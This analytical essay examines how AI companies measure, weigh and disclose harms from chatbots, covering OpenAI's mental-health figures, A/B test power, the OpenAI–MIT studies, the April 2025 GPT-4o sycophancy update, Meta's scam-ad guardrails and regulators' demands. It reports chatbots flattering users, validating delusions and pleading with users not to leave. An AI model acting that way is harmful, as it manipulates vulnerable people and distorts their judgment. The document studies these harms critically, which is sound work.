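The automated tests show the largest gains, and they are the least reliable guide to ordinary use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that other language models graded the responses and that the test sets concentrated on cases its existing models handled badly. OpenAI also warned that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic. Choosing cases that existing models handle badly can by itself produce an apparent gain. Suppose two equally good models each fail on a random 20% of prompts. If a tester keeps only the prompts the first model failed, the first model scores zero and the second scores about 80%. The effect here was less extreme, because the August model still passed 27% of the mental health test and 51% of the emotional reliance test. Across the eleven older categories in the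 same set of tests, the update changed scores by −0.8 to +12.5 percentage points. OpenAI had aimed the update at mental health and reliance, so larger gains there are plausible.

More than 170 clinicians helped with this work, some by writing model answers and others by rating replies. The raters reviewed more than 1,800 replies and agreed on whether a reply was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases, which OpenAI describes as fair reliability. Two clinicians approving replies at random would agree 50% of the time if each approved half of them, and 68% of the time if each approved 80%, in which case 71% would be barely better than chance. The disagreement shows how much any single score depends on who assigns it. But random disagreement usually makes two models look more alike than they are, so it is no reason to think that the clinicians overstated the improvement.

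A later estimate might not settle these questions, because OpenAI cautions that its methods will change and future figures may not be comparable. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users, describes use of its parental controls as encouraging, and announces plans for a trusted-contact feature. Launching a safeguard does not show how many people are still in distress.

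Still, OpenAI published numbers that its critics could examine, and a company that publishes nothing avoids this scrutiny. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature, found that commercial chatbots generally lack independent, verifiable safety testing and incident reporting.

### Why a product test sees the gain and misses the harm

A company can have good intentions and a sound A/B test and still miss a rare harm, because the test is too small. The number of users needed in each group is roughly

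n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²

where p is the usual rate of the outcome and d is the change the company wants to detect. The 16 comes from two conventions. Testers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real change, which requires the change to be about 2.8 times its standard error. The squared standard error of the difference between two groups is 2p(1 − p)/n, and 2 × 2.8² is about 16.

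If half of users return within a week, the company needs 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.01², or 40,000 users per group, to detect a one-percentage-point change. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, it needs 16 × 0.0007 × 0.9993 / 0.00007², or about 2.3 million users per group, to detect a 10% relative rise, to 0.077%. That is 57 times as many users.

In a test with 40,000 users per group, about 28 people in the control group would show the signs, compared with about 31 in a group using a version that raised the rate by 10%. Chance often moves the gap between the groups by seven or eight people, so the test would flag the rise only about 6% of the time, barely above its 5% false alarm rate. The rate would have to nearly double before the test could detect the change reliably. The same test has an 80% chance of detecting the one-point gain in return visits, so a product team would see a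 clear benefit and no significant change in harm. At 800 million users, the missed rise would amount to 56,000 more people a week.

False positives make an increase in harm harder to detect. If half of the flagged users are false positives and the update does not affect their number, a 10% rise in real cases appears as a 5% rise in flagged users, and the company needs four times as many users to detect it.

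OpenAI could run a test of this size. Two groups of 2.3 million users each would have been about 0.6% of its weekly users in October 2025. The test would expose millions of people to a version that could hurt them, but launching that version without a test would expose everyone and leave no comparison group. A smaller firm can study people at higher risk instead. If 2% of them show the signs, detecting a 10% relative rise takes about 78,000 users per group.

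### The OpenAI and MIT studies

Two linked studies published by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in March 2025 show what a company can contribute to this research. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analysed how people used ChatGPT's voice mode in late 2024. The study ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to detect signs such as loneliness, dependence and pet names. It also collected 4,076 survey replies and followed about 6,000 heavy users for up to three months.

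Most of the heavy users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. But the signs appeared regularly in the top tenth, and in more than half of conversations for a few people. Phang and colleagues warn that averages across the platform could hide any effect on this small group, and urge others to study it.

The first finding in the companies' joint summary, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), is that emotional engagement is "rare in real-world usage". This describes the share of conversations, and a small share can still involve many people. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users at the time, so one user in a thousand would have been more than 400,000 people. The summary also describes an analysis of nearly 40 million interactions, but the paper reports about 36 million automated classifications of some 3 million conversations,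 so the summary's figure probably counts classifications.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the second study, a randomised trial, in full. The researchers asked 2,539 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or no set topic, which made nine groups. They had registered their questions in advance, and measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

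The 981 participants who finished were on average a little less lonely than at the start but also socialised less. Those who used the chatbot most socialised less, were more dependent on it and showed more problematic use. The March 2025 version reported better outcomes for voice than for text after adjusting for time spent with the chatbot. That adjustment is risky because the assigned voice may affect how long people talk, and the engaging voice with no set topic was the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users. In the revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects from the assigned conditions, but consistently worse outcomes among people who chose to use the chatbot more.

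The link with heavy use does not show which came first. People with less social contact at the start used ChatGPT slightly more, and something else in their lives may have driven both. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused the overall changes. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week, so the trial would miss any earlier change. It was also too small to detect rare harms. If 0.07% of people show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a group of 981 would be expected to include fewer than one such person.

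OpenAI's involvement made much of this research possible. It supplied accounts with personalities that ordinary users could not select, and it could link survey answers to actual use, which outsiders can't do without its help. It also allowed publication of a finding that its heaviest users fared worst.

Outsiders cannot check important parts of the research OpenAI did with MIT. Only OpenAI's staff analysed the platform data, while MIT's researchers advised on the survey questions. To protect privacy, the system kept the classifiers' labels but not the conversations. Phang and colleagues validated each classifier on a small set of internal examples and published its instructions. Others can therefore apply the classifiers elsewhere, but nobody can rerun them on the original conversations to look for missed cases. For the trial, OpenAI removed personal data from the transcripts before passing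 them to MIT. Neither paper names a funder in its acknowledgements, and the description of the $100 paid to each participant who finished does not identify who paid it. Readers need to know who funded the work because research paid for by an interested company tends to reach conclusions that favour it, a pattern called the *funding effect*.

Both studies also excluded people who said they were under 18. OpenAI's researchers believe that users should opt in to any experiment on emotional wellbeing, which is a sound principle. But developers usually don't ask users to opt in to an ordinary A/B test of how a new personality affects engagement, even though the test may affect wellbeing just as much.

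### What longer and independent studies add

Outsiders have since run the longer studies that companies could have run. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a university study, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them, and tended to use them more for companionship and confide in them more. Sustained users tended to have lower wellbeing, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person.

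The associations were small. Heavier use at the start had no significant direct link with wellbeing a year later, and the indirect link through continued use was about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers measured later chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing in the same survey, so they can't tell which changed first. People who were already withdrawing may have turned to chatbots. The researchers also lost 63% of participants, and adjusted their estimates of later use for differences between those who stayed and those who left.

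*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes another year-long study, of adults in four English-speaking countries. The study suggests that loneliness leads people to chatbots and that using them for companionship then adds to the loneliness. Neither study assigned people to use a chatbot, so neither can rule out other causes.

Trials with a better comparison group have been short. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to either chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a 21-day trial of this kind with 183 people, and reports that the word games were more habit-forming over the next four weeks. That counts against the idea that companions are addictive by nature. But with about 90 people per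 group, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, and it would almost certainly miss a serious harm that affects one user in a thousand.

### A protocol for measuring the harm

A regulator, or a company that wants others to believe its results, could require the following.

1. **Fix the outcomes in advance.** Before anyone sees the data, the company publishes its outcomes, thresholds, groups of users, stopping date and the smallest increase in harm that would matter. At least one outcome should concern the user's life, such as time spent with other people. If the company later changes a definition, it reports the old and new versions side by side for a year.

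2. **Count people and check the detector.** The company reports affected users each week and over a year, with message counts as a supplement. Outside clinicians review a random sample of flagged conversations and a larger sample of unflagged ones, including many that narrowly missed the threshold. They do so with users' consent or under strict privacy controls, and the company publishes the resulting error rates.

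3. **Follow people for at least a year.** When a company launches a major change, it can keep a randomly chosen group on the earlier version, unless that version is known to be dangerous. It continues measuring harm after the engagement result is clear, and reports how many people dropped out and how they differed from those who stayed.

4. **Report vulnerable groups separately.** These include minors, people with a history of mental illness, people who were lonely at the start and the heaviest 1% of users. Each group must be large enough to reveal the harm in question. Williams and Scurrell propose tests for six stages of life, including measures of how long people take to disengage, and recommend continued outside monitoring after release. Studies of minors need parental consent and a rule for stopping early if participants get worse.

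5. **Require evidence that the harm is small.** A change should not pass simply because the test found no significant harm. If each group of 40,000 has 28 cases, the result is still compatible with a rise of more than half. The company should have to show that even the top of the plausible range lies below the limit it set in advance.

6. **Have outsiders do the analysis.** Researchers whom the company can't dismiss run the registered analysis on the original records in a secure system. They may publish without the company's approval, though it can check the draft for private information and attach a reply. The company may have to pay, but an independent body should choose the researchers and hold the money. Data-access laws could give them a right to the records.

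The full protocol would be expensive for a small companion app, and some apps have too few users to detect a rare harm. Small firms could pool their data under the same definitions, or a regulator could let them test only users at high risk. A firm that can do neither should report the smallest increase in harm that its study could have detected, so that readers don't conclude the app is safe when the sample was too small to show harm.

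## Deciding whether to fix a harm when the fix costs revenue

A company that cares only about profit will fix a harm when the income it would lose by fixing it is smaller than the expected penalties plus the business it expects to lose through damaged trust. This rule shows which figures matter to the decision, but it does not predict every decision, because many people inside AI companies would accept some loss to protect users.

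### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A companion app shows messages pleading with users to stay when they say goodbye, and 20,000 users a year come to serious harm as a result. Dropping the messages would cost the company $10 million a year in cancelled subscriptions. For each harmed user, the company expects to pay $200 in penalties (a 1% chance of paying $20,000) and to lose $400 in business as other people hear about the harm. Keeping the messages would therefore cost 20,000 × $600, or $12 million a year, so the company drops them.

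Now suppose the company's researchers study only adults and so miss a fifth of the harmed users. They report 16,000 harmed users, the expected cost falls to $9.6 million, and the company keeps the pleas. The break-even point is about 16,700 users, so an undercount of 17% is enough to reverse the decision.

Delay also favors keeping the pleas. Removing them loses subscriptions at once, but penalties for keeping them may take years to arrive. If the penalties come after five years and the company discounts future money at 15% a year, it values the $200 at about $100. The expected cost of keeping the pleas is then about $10 million, which makes the decision a toss-up even with an accurate count.

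The rule also leaves out most of the harm. If each harmed user loses $3,000 in earnings and medical bills, the total is $60 million a year, six times the cost of the fix. The company counts only the $12 million that it bears itself.

A/B tests measure lost revenue much better than rare harm, so a manager will often have a firm estimate of the revenue loss but none of the harm, and will be tempted to treat the harm as zero.

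### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had such a blank in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It published two accounts of what went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with much more detail.

According to the second account, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and it believes the changes together weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that this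 happened generally.

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and safety tests, has experienced staff try the model by hand, and gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test. This update generally did well in the automated tests, and the users liked it, but some of the expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests on which OpenAI based release decisions measured sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

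The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that the company selected a handful of versions from many candidates, based on the highest scores for intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those. The winner was a version staff called HH. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI had written that it looks at "usage patterns" in A/B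 tests, but it did not mention in either of its accounts that HH raised return visits.

According to the reporting, a member of the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, said the team had told colleagues that HH felt off because it prolonged conversations and flattered users too readily. Three employees said the team had set up an internal Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection, but the employees' version suggests that the company had a more specific warning than it admitted.

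Neither version shows that anyone at OpenAI weighed revenue against harm. The employees describe a conflict between metrics and judgment, in which the company followed the metrics. But one of those metrics was the return rate, which matters to the business, and the company had no measure of sycophancy to weigh against it.

The rollback was also less complete than it sounded. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was GG, a late-March update that was also sycophantic. Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. According to the reporters, OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. So it removed the flattery that people were mocking and kept a milder form that fewer noticed. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people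 who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The count does not show how many of these crises GG caused.

OpenAI promised to treat issues such as deception and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users opt in to trying models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In its first account, it also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is a better guide than a thumbs-up after one reply but still doesn't measure harm.

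### Growth targets after the rollback

OpenAI has made substantial changes since then. In August 2025, it replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. A team from Stanford and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems but unable to detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI said it had since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. The company also began searching chats for talk of suicide and self-harm, encouraging breaks in long sessions, and alerting parents when a child indicated plans for self-harm.

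Some users found the safer model cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told all staff that the new version was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He linked to a memo that listed among its goals a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year. That month Altman said the company had managed to mitigate the serious mental health issues and could relax its restrictions. Users could choose a friendlier personality, and adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the reporters that the company wants to help users reach their goals, and that it tracks whether they return because that shows ChatGPT is useful.

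A growth target does not prove that OpenAI loosened its safeguards, since a faster or more accurate chatbot also attracts users. But HH had shown six months earlier that a more flattering chatbot could help meet such a target. A team under pressure to gain 5% in a few weeks has little time to find out whether it has made the chatbot better or just more flattering.

The pressure on OpenAI continued in December 2025, when Altman declared a "code red" and told staff that the company would delay other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). The aims included better personalisation, speed and reliability, according to Quartz. OpenAI was prepared to postpone a new source of income to protect use of its main product. It still missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and continued to struggle with cancelled subscriptions, according to Bloomberg's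 *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

GPT-4o outlasted its time as the default because its fans persuaded OpenAI to keep it. OpenAI eventually set its retirement date as 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of users still chose it every day. Fortune (2026) puts that at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its 800 million weekly users, the figure would be 800,000. Many were angry, but on either estimate OpenAI was risking a very small part of its business.

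Competition makes such decisions harder because users who dislike a more candid chatbot can switch to a rival that still flatters them. If a rule required every company to make the fix, each would lose less revenue by making it. In the worked example, if half of the $10 million loss came from users leaving for other apps that plead, a general ban on pleading would cut the loss to $5 million, and the company would drop the pleas even if it relied on the flawed study.

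### Meta's limits on fighting scam advertisements

Neither OpenAI nor the Times put a dollar value on HH's extra visits. Internal Meta documents do contain dollar figures for a different harm, fraudulent advertisements on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Reuters described the documents in a series that began in November 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the series. The conflict is more direct than with a flattering chatbot, because fraudsters pay Meta for every advertisement it shows.

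In late 2024, Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said it included many legitimate advertisements and that Meta had later found the true share to be lower, but he declined to give the new figure.

Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems estimated the probability of fraud at 95% or more. Any such threshold implies a judgment about how harmful each kind of mistake is. If leaving a fraudster in place does harm F and banning an honest advertiser does harm H, a ban is worthwhile when the probability of fraud, p, satisfies pF > (1 − p)H. A 95% threshold therefore makes sense if H = 19F, meaning that banning one honest advertiser is as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters in place.

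Meta charged suspected fraudsters more in its advertising auctions, so they won fewer of them, which makes a high threshold easier to defend. The surcharge also brought in more money from the scams that still ran. Stone said that tests showed a decline in scam reports and a slight decline in advertising revenue, which counts against the suspicion that Meta introduced the surcharge to make money. It is harder to explain on safety grounds why a small advertiser could be blocked after eight flags for financial fraud while some big spenders received more than 500 without losing their accounts.

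According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue in the first half of the year, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the team's manager wrote. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

If the manager's description is right, the limit was a guardrail metric in reverse, protecting revenue from a team that was trying to stop fraud. Once a team reaches such a limit, finding more fraud does not lead to more enforcement. Honest advertisements blocked by mistake also counted towards the limit, which gave the team another reason to act only on the clearest cases.

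The limit was about one sixty-seventh of the 10.1% that Meta had estimated, but the team could probably remove a larger share of the scams than that, because another advertisement usually replaces one that Meta blocks. If a fraudster would have paid $10 and the next bidder pays $9, Meta loses only $1. Meta also planned to reduce the harm at a pace that its revenue could absorb, cutting the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027.

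Meta's staff also made a comparison very close to the decision rule. They expected regulatory penalties of up to $1 billion. In a document from November 2024, they estimated that the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months, and concluded that this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. According to the same document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was the company's policy.

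Meta acted when Taiwan threatened a larger penalty. The company had estimated that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%, or about $7.9 billion a year at 2024 levels. It chose not to do so unless the law required it. Taiwan then required verification and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, and the company rushed to comply. Taiwan ended up fining it only about $590,000 in 2025.

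In Meta's own tests, verification immediately cut scam advertisements by up to 29% in the markets that required it. Taiwan's government reports a 96% fall in investment scams, but it credits all its measures, including its own detection system. A national penalty changed the decision only for users in that country. Meta's system showed the blocked advertisements to people in other countries, which recovered much of the lost revenue and moved the harm there.

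Meta calls the Reuters reporting a selective view that distorts its approach, and said in November 2025 that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. PPC Land (2026) reports that Meta aims to get 90% of its advertising revenue from verified advertisers by the end of 2026, up from 70%. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a complaint of 22 October that draws on the Reuters documents and alleges that Meta knowingly exposed users to fraud. MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reports that Meta argued in an earlier case that keeping all misleading content from users is impossible and that its terms of service do not promise it.

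### The attorneys general's letter

State officials have tried to change how AI companies make these decisions. On 9 December 2025, attorneys general from across the United States wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic, Character Technologies and Replika. They warned that sycophantic and delusional replies might already break state laws on consumer protection, defective products and children's privacy. They cited OpenAI's account of training on thumbs-up ratings as an example of what causes such replies.

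The letter makes 16 requests. The sixth reads, in full, "Separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety." The seventh is for companies to name the executives responsible for harmful outputs and product releases, and to judge employees and leaders partly on safety results. The eighth is for them to accept outside audits that regulators can review, and to let independent researchers test models before release and publish their findings without permission. Others cover recalls, warnings, incident logs and protection for employees who raise concerns.

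The sentence about revenue matches almost word for word one in the Georgetown Law proposals from a month earlier. The attorneys general left out some of that document's stricter ideas, such as publishing who authorised each release and ensuring that executives' pay does not reward sycophantic designs that raise retention.

The Pennsylvania Attorney General, one of the four who led the effort, said the coalition wanted meetings and a commitment to the changes by 16 January 2026. OpenAI told the Epoch Times, in a report carried by California Insider, that it was reviewing the letter and shared the officials' concerns. It described its work training ChatGPT to recognise distress, but did not address revenue, pay or audits. Microsoft declined to comment, and Google and Character Technologies had not replied by publication. Any formal replies to the letter do not appear to be public. The letter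 cannot compel any of the changes by itself, but a company that ignored it would find it harder to claim later that it had not been warned.

### How a company could separate the two

The attorneys general did not define separation. Complete separation is impossible, because the chief executive answers for both revenue and safety. But a company can keep the people who estimate a harm away from revenue targets. It can also require safety staff to rule out every version that exceeds a harm limit before product staff choose the most commercially successful of the remaining versions.

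OpenAI followed roughly that order in April 2025, since HH was among the candidates that had done well on safety tests. The order did not stop HH because the tests did not cover sycophancy. It can work only if the company sets a limit for the specific harm before it sees how the change affects engagement. In the worked example, with a limit of 5,000 harmed users, the company would have had to drop the pleas whether its researchers counted 20,000 or 16,000. The company must also decide in advance that the harm limit overrides any revenue guardrail. Otherwise, managers will settle each conflict individually, after seeing the sales figures.

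A safety team with a veto can deal with harms that nobody thought to measure. The Model Behavior team could have stopped HH if it had held a veto and been willing to use it based on an impression. In May 2025, by contrast, Meta's safety staff wanted to check that colleagues responsible for advertising growth would not object to closing a small group of accounts that overwhelmingly ran banned advertisements.

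A team's veto offers little protection if management can dissolve the team. In the second half of 2024, a Meta team working on advertisements from China helped cut scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% of the company's advertising revenue from the country. Meta told the team to pause after input from its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. A company could protect such a team by requiring board approval to cut it and a signed explanation from anyone who overrules it. But people who are blamed for harmful releases and get no credit for useful ones may block features that would have helped many users.

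Whether tying pay to safety discourages harmful releases depends on the bonus formula. A manager could earn a bonus of up to $100,000, with $80,000 depending on user growth and $20,000 on staying within a harm limit. If an update that makes the AI flatter users would meet the growth target but break the limit, she earns $80,000 by releasing it and $20,000 by holding it back. If breaking the limit cancels the whole bonus, she earns nothing by releasing it. But she then has a strong reason to hope nobody finds the harm, so someone outside her control has to measure it. Executives who own shares also gain from growth, whatever their bonus formula.

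**A board committee**, unlike a safety team, has authority over the chief executive. However, directors usually depend on management for information and are also responsible for the company's commercial success. Their formal power can also be hard to use, as OpenAI's board found when it dismissed Altman in 2023 and took him back within days. A committee will do better if safety staff report to it directly and it sees their results before management edits them.

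Outside advisers can bring knowledge that the company lacks, but they seldom control the decision. In 2025, OpenAI set up a council of experts on mental health and human-computer interaction. The company said it would ask them how erotic conversations might affect users' wellbeing, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already announced that such conversations were coming. Meta hired the consultancy Propellerfish to find out why its Chinese business produced so many banned advertisements. Propellerfish warned that "Meta's own behaviour and policies" were part of the cause, while Meta was winding down its special enforcement effort in China. An outside auditor with a right to publish its findings would be harder to ignore.

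Regulators can test any of these arrangements by asking for examples. Georgetown Law suggests asking how often safety reviews overrode monetisation in the past year, and when the company last changed a revenue goal to make a model safer. OpenAI could cite its 2021 decision to bar developers from using its models for adult content, which followed an internal debate about users' attachment to Replika. A full answer would also include that by October 2025, when it was aiming to increase daily users by 5%, OpenAI was planning to allow such content in ChatGPT itself.

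## Reading what companies disclose about these harms

Most people who judge how an AI company handles a harm have to rely on what the company publishes, because they cannot question its executives or see its internal test results. These publications include safety reports released with its models, website posts, usage and safety policies, and investor filings. Different rules apply to each, and each can mislead by leaving something out.

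### Safety reports

Before releasing a model, developers test it and describe the tests in a safety report, called a system card or model card. Laws in California and the European Union now require some reporting on the most advanced models, but mainly about catastrophic risks. Developers largely decide what to report about flattery or dependence, and which outsiders test their models. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that companies test their models for many risks but often give too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Only some companies let outsiders test a model before release.

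A safety report may cover a different model from the one running the product people use. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, a McGill University study, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) found that their free ChatGPT account ran on the smaller GPT-5.3-mini 93% of the time and on the flagship GPT-5.5 the other 7%. A report on the flagship alone would give free users little information about the replies they get.

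A report can also mislead by including the reduction in harmful replies but leaving out how the fix affected use of the product. If a fix halved flattery and no users left, the company could probably have reduced it further. Readers need to know if the company stopped there because return visits began to drop.

### Company posts

Company posts are voluntary, have no set form, and need no outside check before publication, although consumer law forbids deceptive claims. OpenAI published its estimates of users in distress in such a post. The unit of measurement in a post needs particular attention because the company can choose it.

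Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for conversations with Claude in which people may be handing over their own judgment. Anthropic counted it as attachment when someone treated Claude as a romantic partner, and as dependency when someone wrote that they couldn't get through the day without Claude. The Decoder reports rates of one in 1,200 interactions for attachment and one in 2,500 for dependency.

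These figures are shares of interactions, not of people. If everyone has 20 conversations a month, the share of people who show attachment in that month could range from one in 1,200, if the same people show it every time, to about one in 60, if each case involves a different person.

Anthropic has also published unflattering findings. *Who's in Charge?* reports that conversations with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons Anthropic could not identify, and that users tended to rate such conversations more highly. Publishing a measure of harm alongside a measure of what users like comes close to giving readers what they most need, though ratings don't show whether people came back more often.

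In another report, Anthropic explained why it had left a problem unfixed. According to the Indian news site ThePrint, Claude was most likely to tell people what they wanted to hear when they asked about spirituality, for instance by playing along as a fortune teller. Anthropic had not prioritized this because spirituality accounted for less than 5% of conversations seeking guidance, while relationships, where flattery is also common, accounted for three times as many. Companies rarely give such reasons, and this one is open to challenge because a count of conversations doesn't measure how badly each person was hurt.

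### Usage and safety policies

Policies state what users may do and how the company will protect them. Privacy law requires some of this, but much of the rest is voluntary. Because users must accept the terms of use, these terms often bind them more tightly than they bind the company. Policies usually omit any evidence that the company enforces them.

Rules about minors show the problem. Steel and colleagues found that none of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI verified age at sign-up. OpenAI and Meta try to infer which users are under 18. Anthropic restricts Claude to adults but asks for proof only if it later sees signs that a user may be younger. Google lets parents switch Gemini on for children under 13. None of the companies publishes error rates for age inference, so readers can't tell from the policies how many minors get the adult version. If 10 million teenagers use a chatbot, a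 system that misses one in ten would give a million of them the adult version, while one that misses four in ten would give it to 4 million.

An adults-only rule can also cover less than it appears to. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), which rates Claude a moderate risk for teenagers, points out that Anthropic licenses the model to other companies. Few teenagers report using Claude directly, but more may use it through those companies' products.

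### Filings to investors

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must file a description of the main risks to the investment. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission review the filing and can ask for changes, but they don't test the product. The company's auditors check its accounts but not its safety claims. The main check on these disclosures comes later, through lawsuits by investors who lost money.

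The US Supreme Court held in 2024 that under the main anti-fraud rule, investors can sue over half-truths but not over pure silence. A common half-truth is to warn that something "may" happen when it already has. The law on share offerings also makes a company liable for omitting facts that the filing had to include.

Anthropic's 2026 prospectus has an unusually long discussion of risk, as CBS News reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But according to Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI only once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of skills. Chakravorti runs a register of AI harms and wants companies to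 file a separate statement of risks to the public, so he has a stake in finding gaps. Still, he is right that a prospectus covers harm to users only where it might cost shareholders money.

Delaware law requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti says the company's disclosures describe effort more than results.

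OpenAI's risk factors are not yet public because the company submitted its draft IPO filing confidentially in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. That month, several states subpoenaed the company over the safety of ChatGPT's users, according to ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026). When the filing becomes public, readers can check whether it presents such investigations as events that have occurred or only as possibilities, and whether its growth figures include the heaviest users without any discussion of the harm found among them.

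### Six companies compared

The table compares disclosures by six companies. "None found" means no figure turned up in the company documents and outside studies discussed here, though one may exist. Several entries describe models the companies have since replaced.

| Company | Sycophancy | Emotional reliance | Minors | Can outsiders repeat the tests? | Engagement results beside harm results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
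| OpenAI | Test scores in the GPT-5 system card (2025) | 0.15% of weekly users show signs; 97% of replies acceptable on a hard test (2025) | Predicts age; no error rate | No, the test conversations are private | No figures, though it said users liked the 2025 update it withdrew |
| Anthropic | Test results, and findings by subject | Attachment in 1 in 1,200 interactions, dependency in 1 in 2,500 | Adults only; no error rate for detecting minors | Partly; it has released a testing tool, but not the conversations | User ratings, but no return rates |
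| Google | None found | None found | Child-safety tests; parents can allow under-13s | Not fully | None found |
| Meta | None found | None found | Infers age; no error rate | No test found to repeat | None found |
| Character.AI | None found | None found | Said in 2025 it would end open-ended chat for under-18s; no error rate found | No test found to repeat | None found |
| xAI | Covered in the Grok 4 model card (2025) | None found | None found | Not fully | None found |

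OpenAI and Anthropic look worse than the others on emotional reliance only because they published numbers. Penalising them for this would discourage the other four companies from publishing any.

### Whether silence is bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate papers in 1981 that buyers should take a seller's silence as bad news. The argument assumes that sellers know the quality of their product and can prove it at no cost, and that buyers know this.

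In a hypothetical market of ten companion apps, each made by a different company, the safest app harms one user in every 10,000, the next harms two, and so on up to ten. If no company publishes its figure, customers assume the average, 5.5, so the companies with the five safest apps gain by publishing. Customers then realise that the remaining apps harm between six and ten users, and assume eight. The companies whose apps harm six and seven now gain by publishing too. This continues until only the company with the worst app has nothing to gain by publishing, and customers can infer its figure because it hasn't published.

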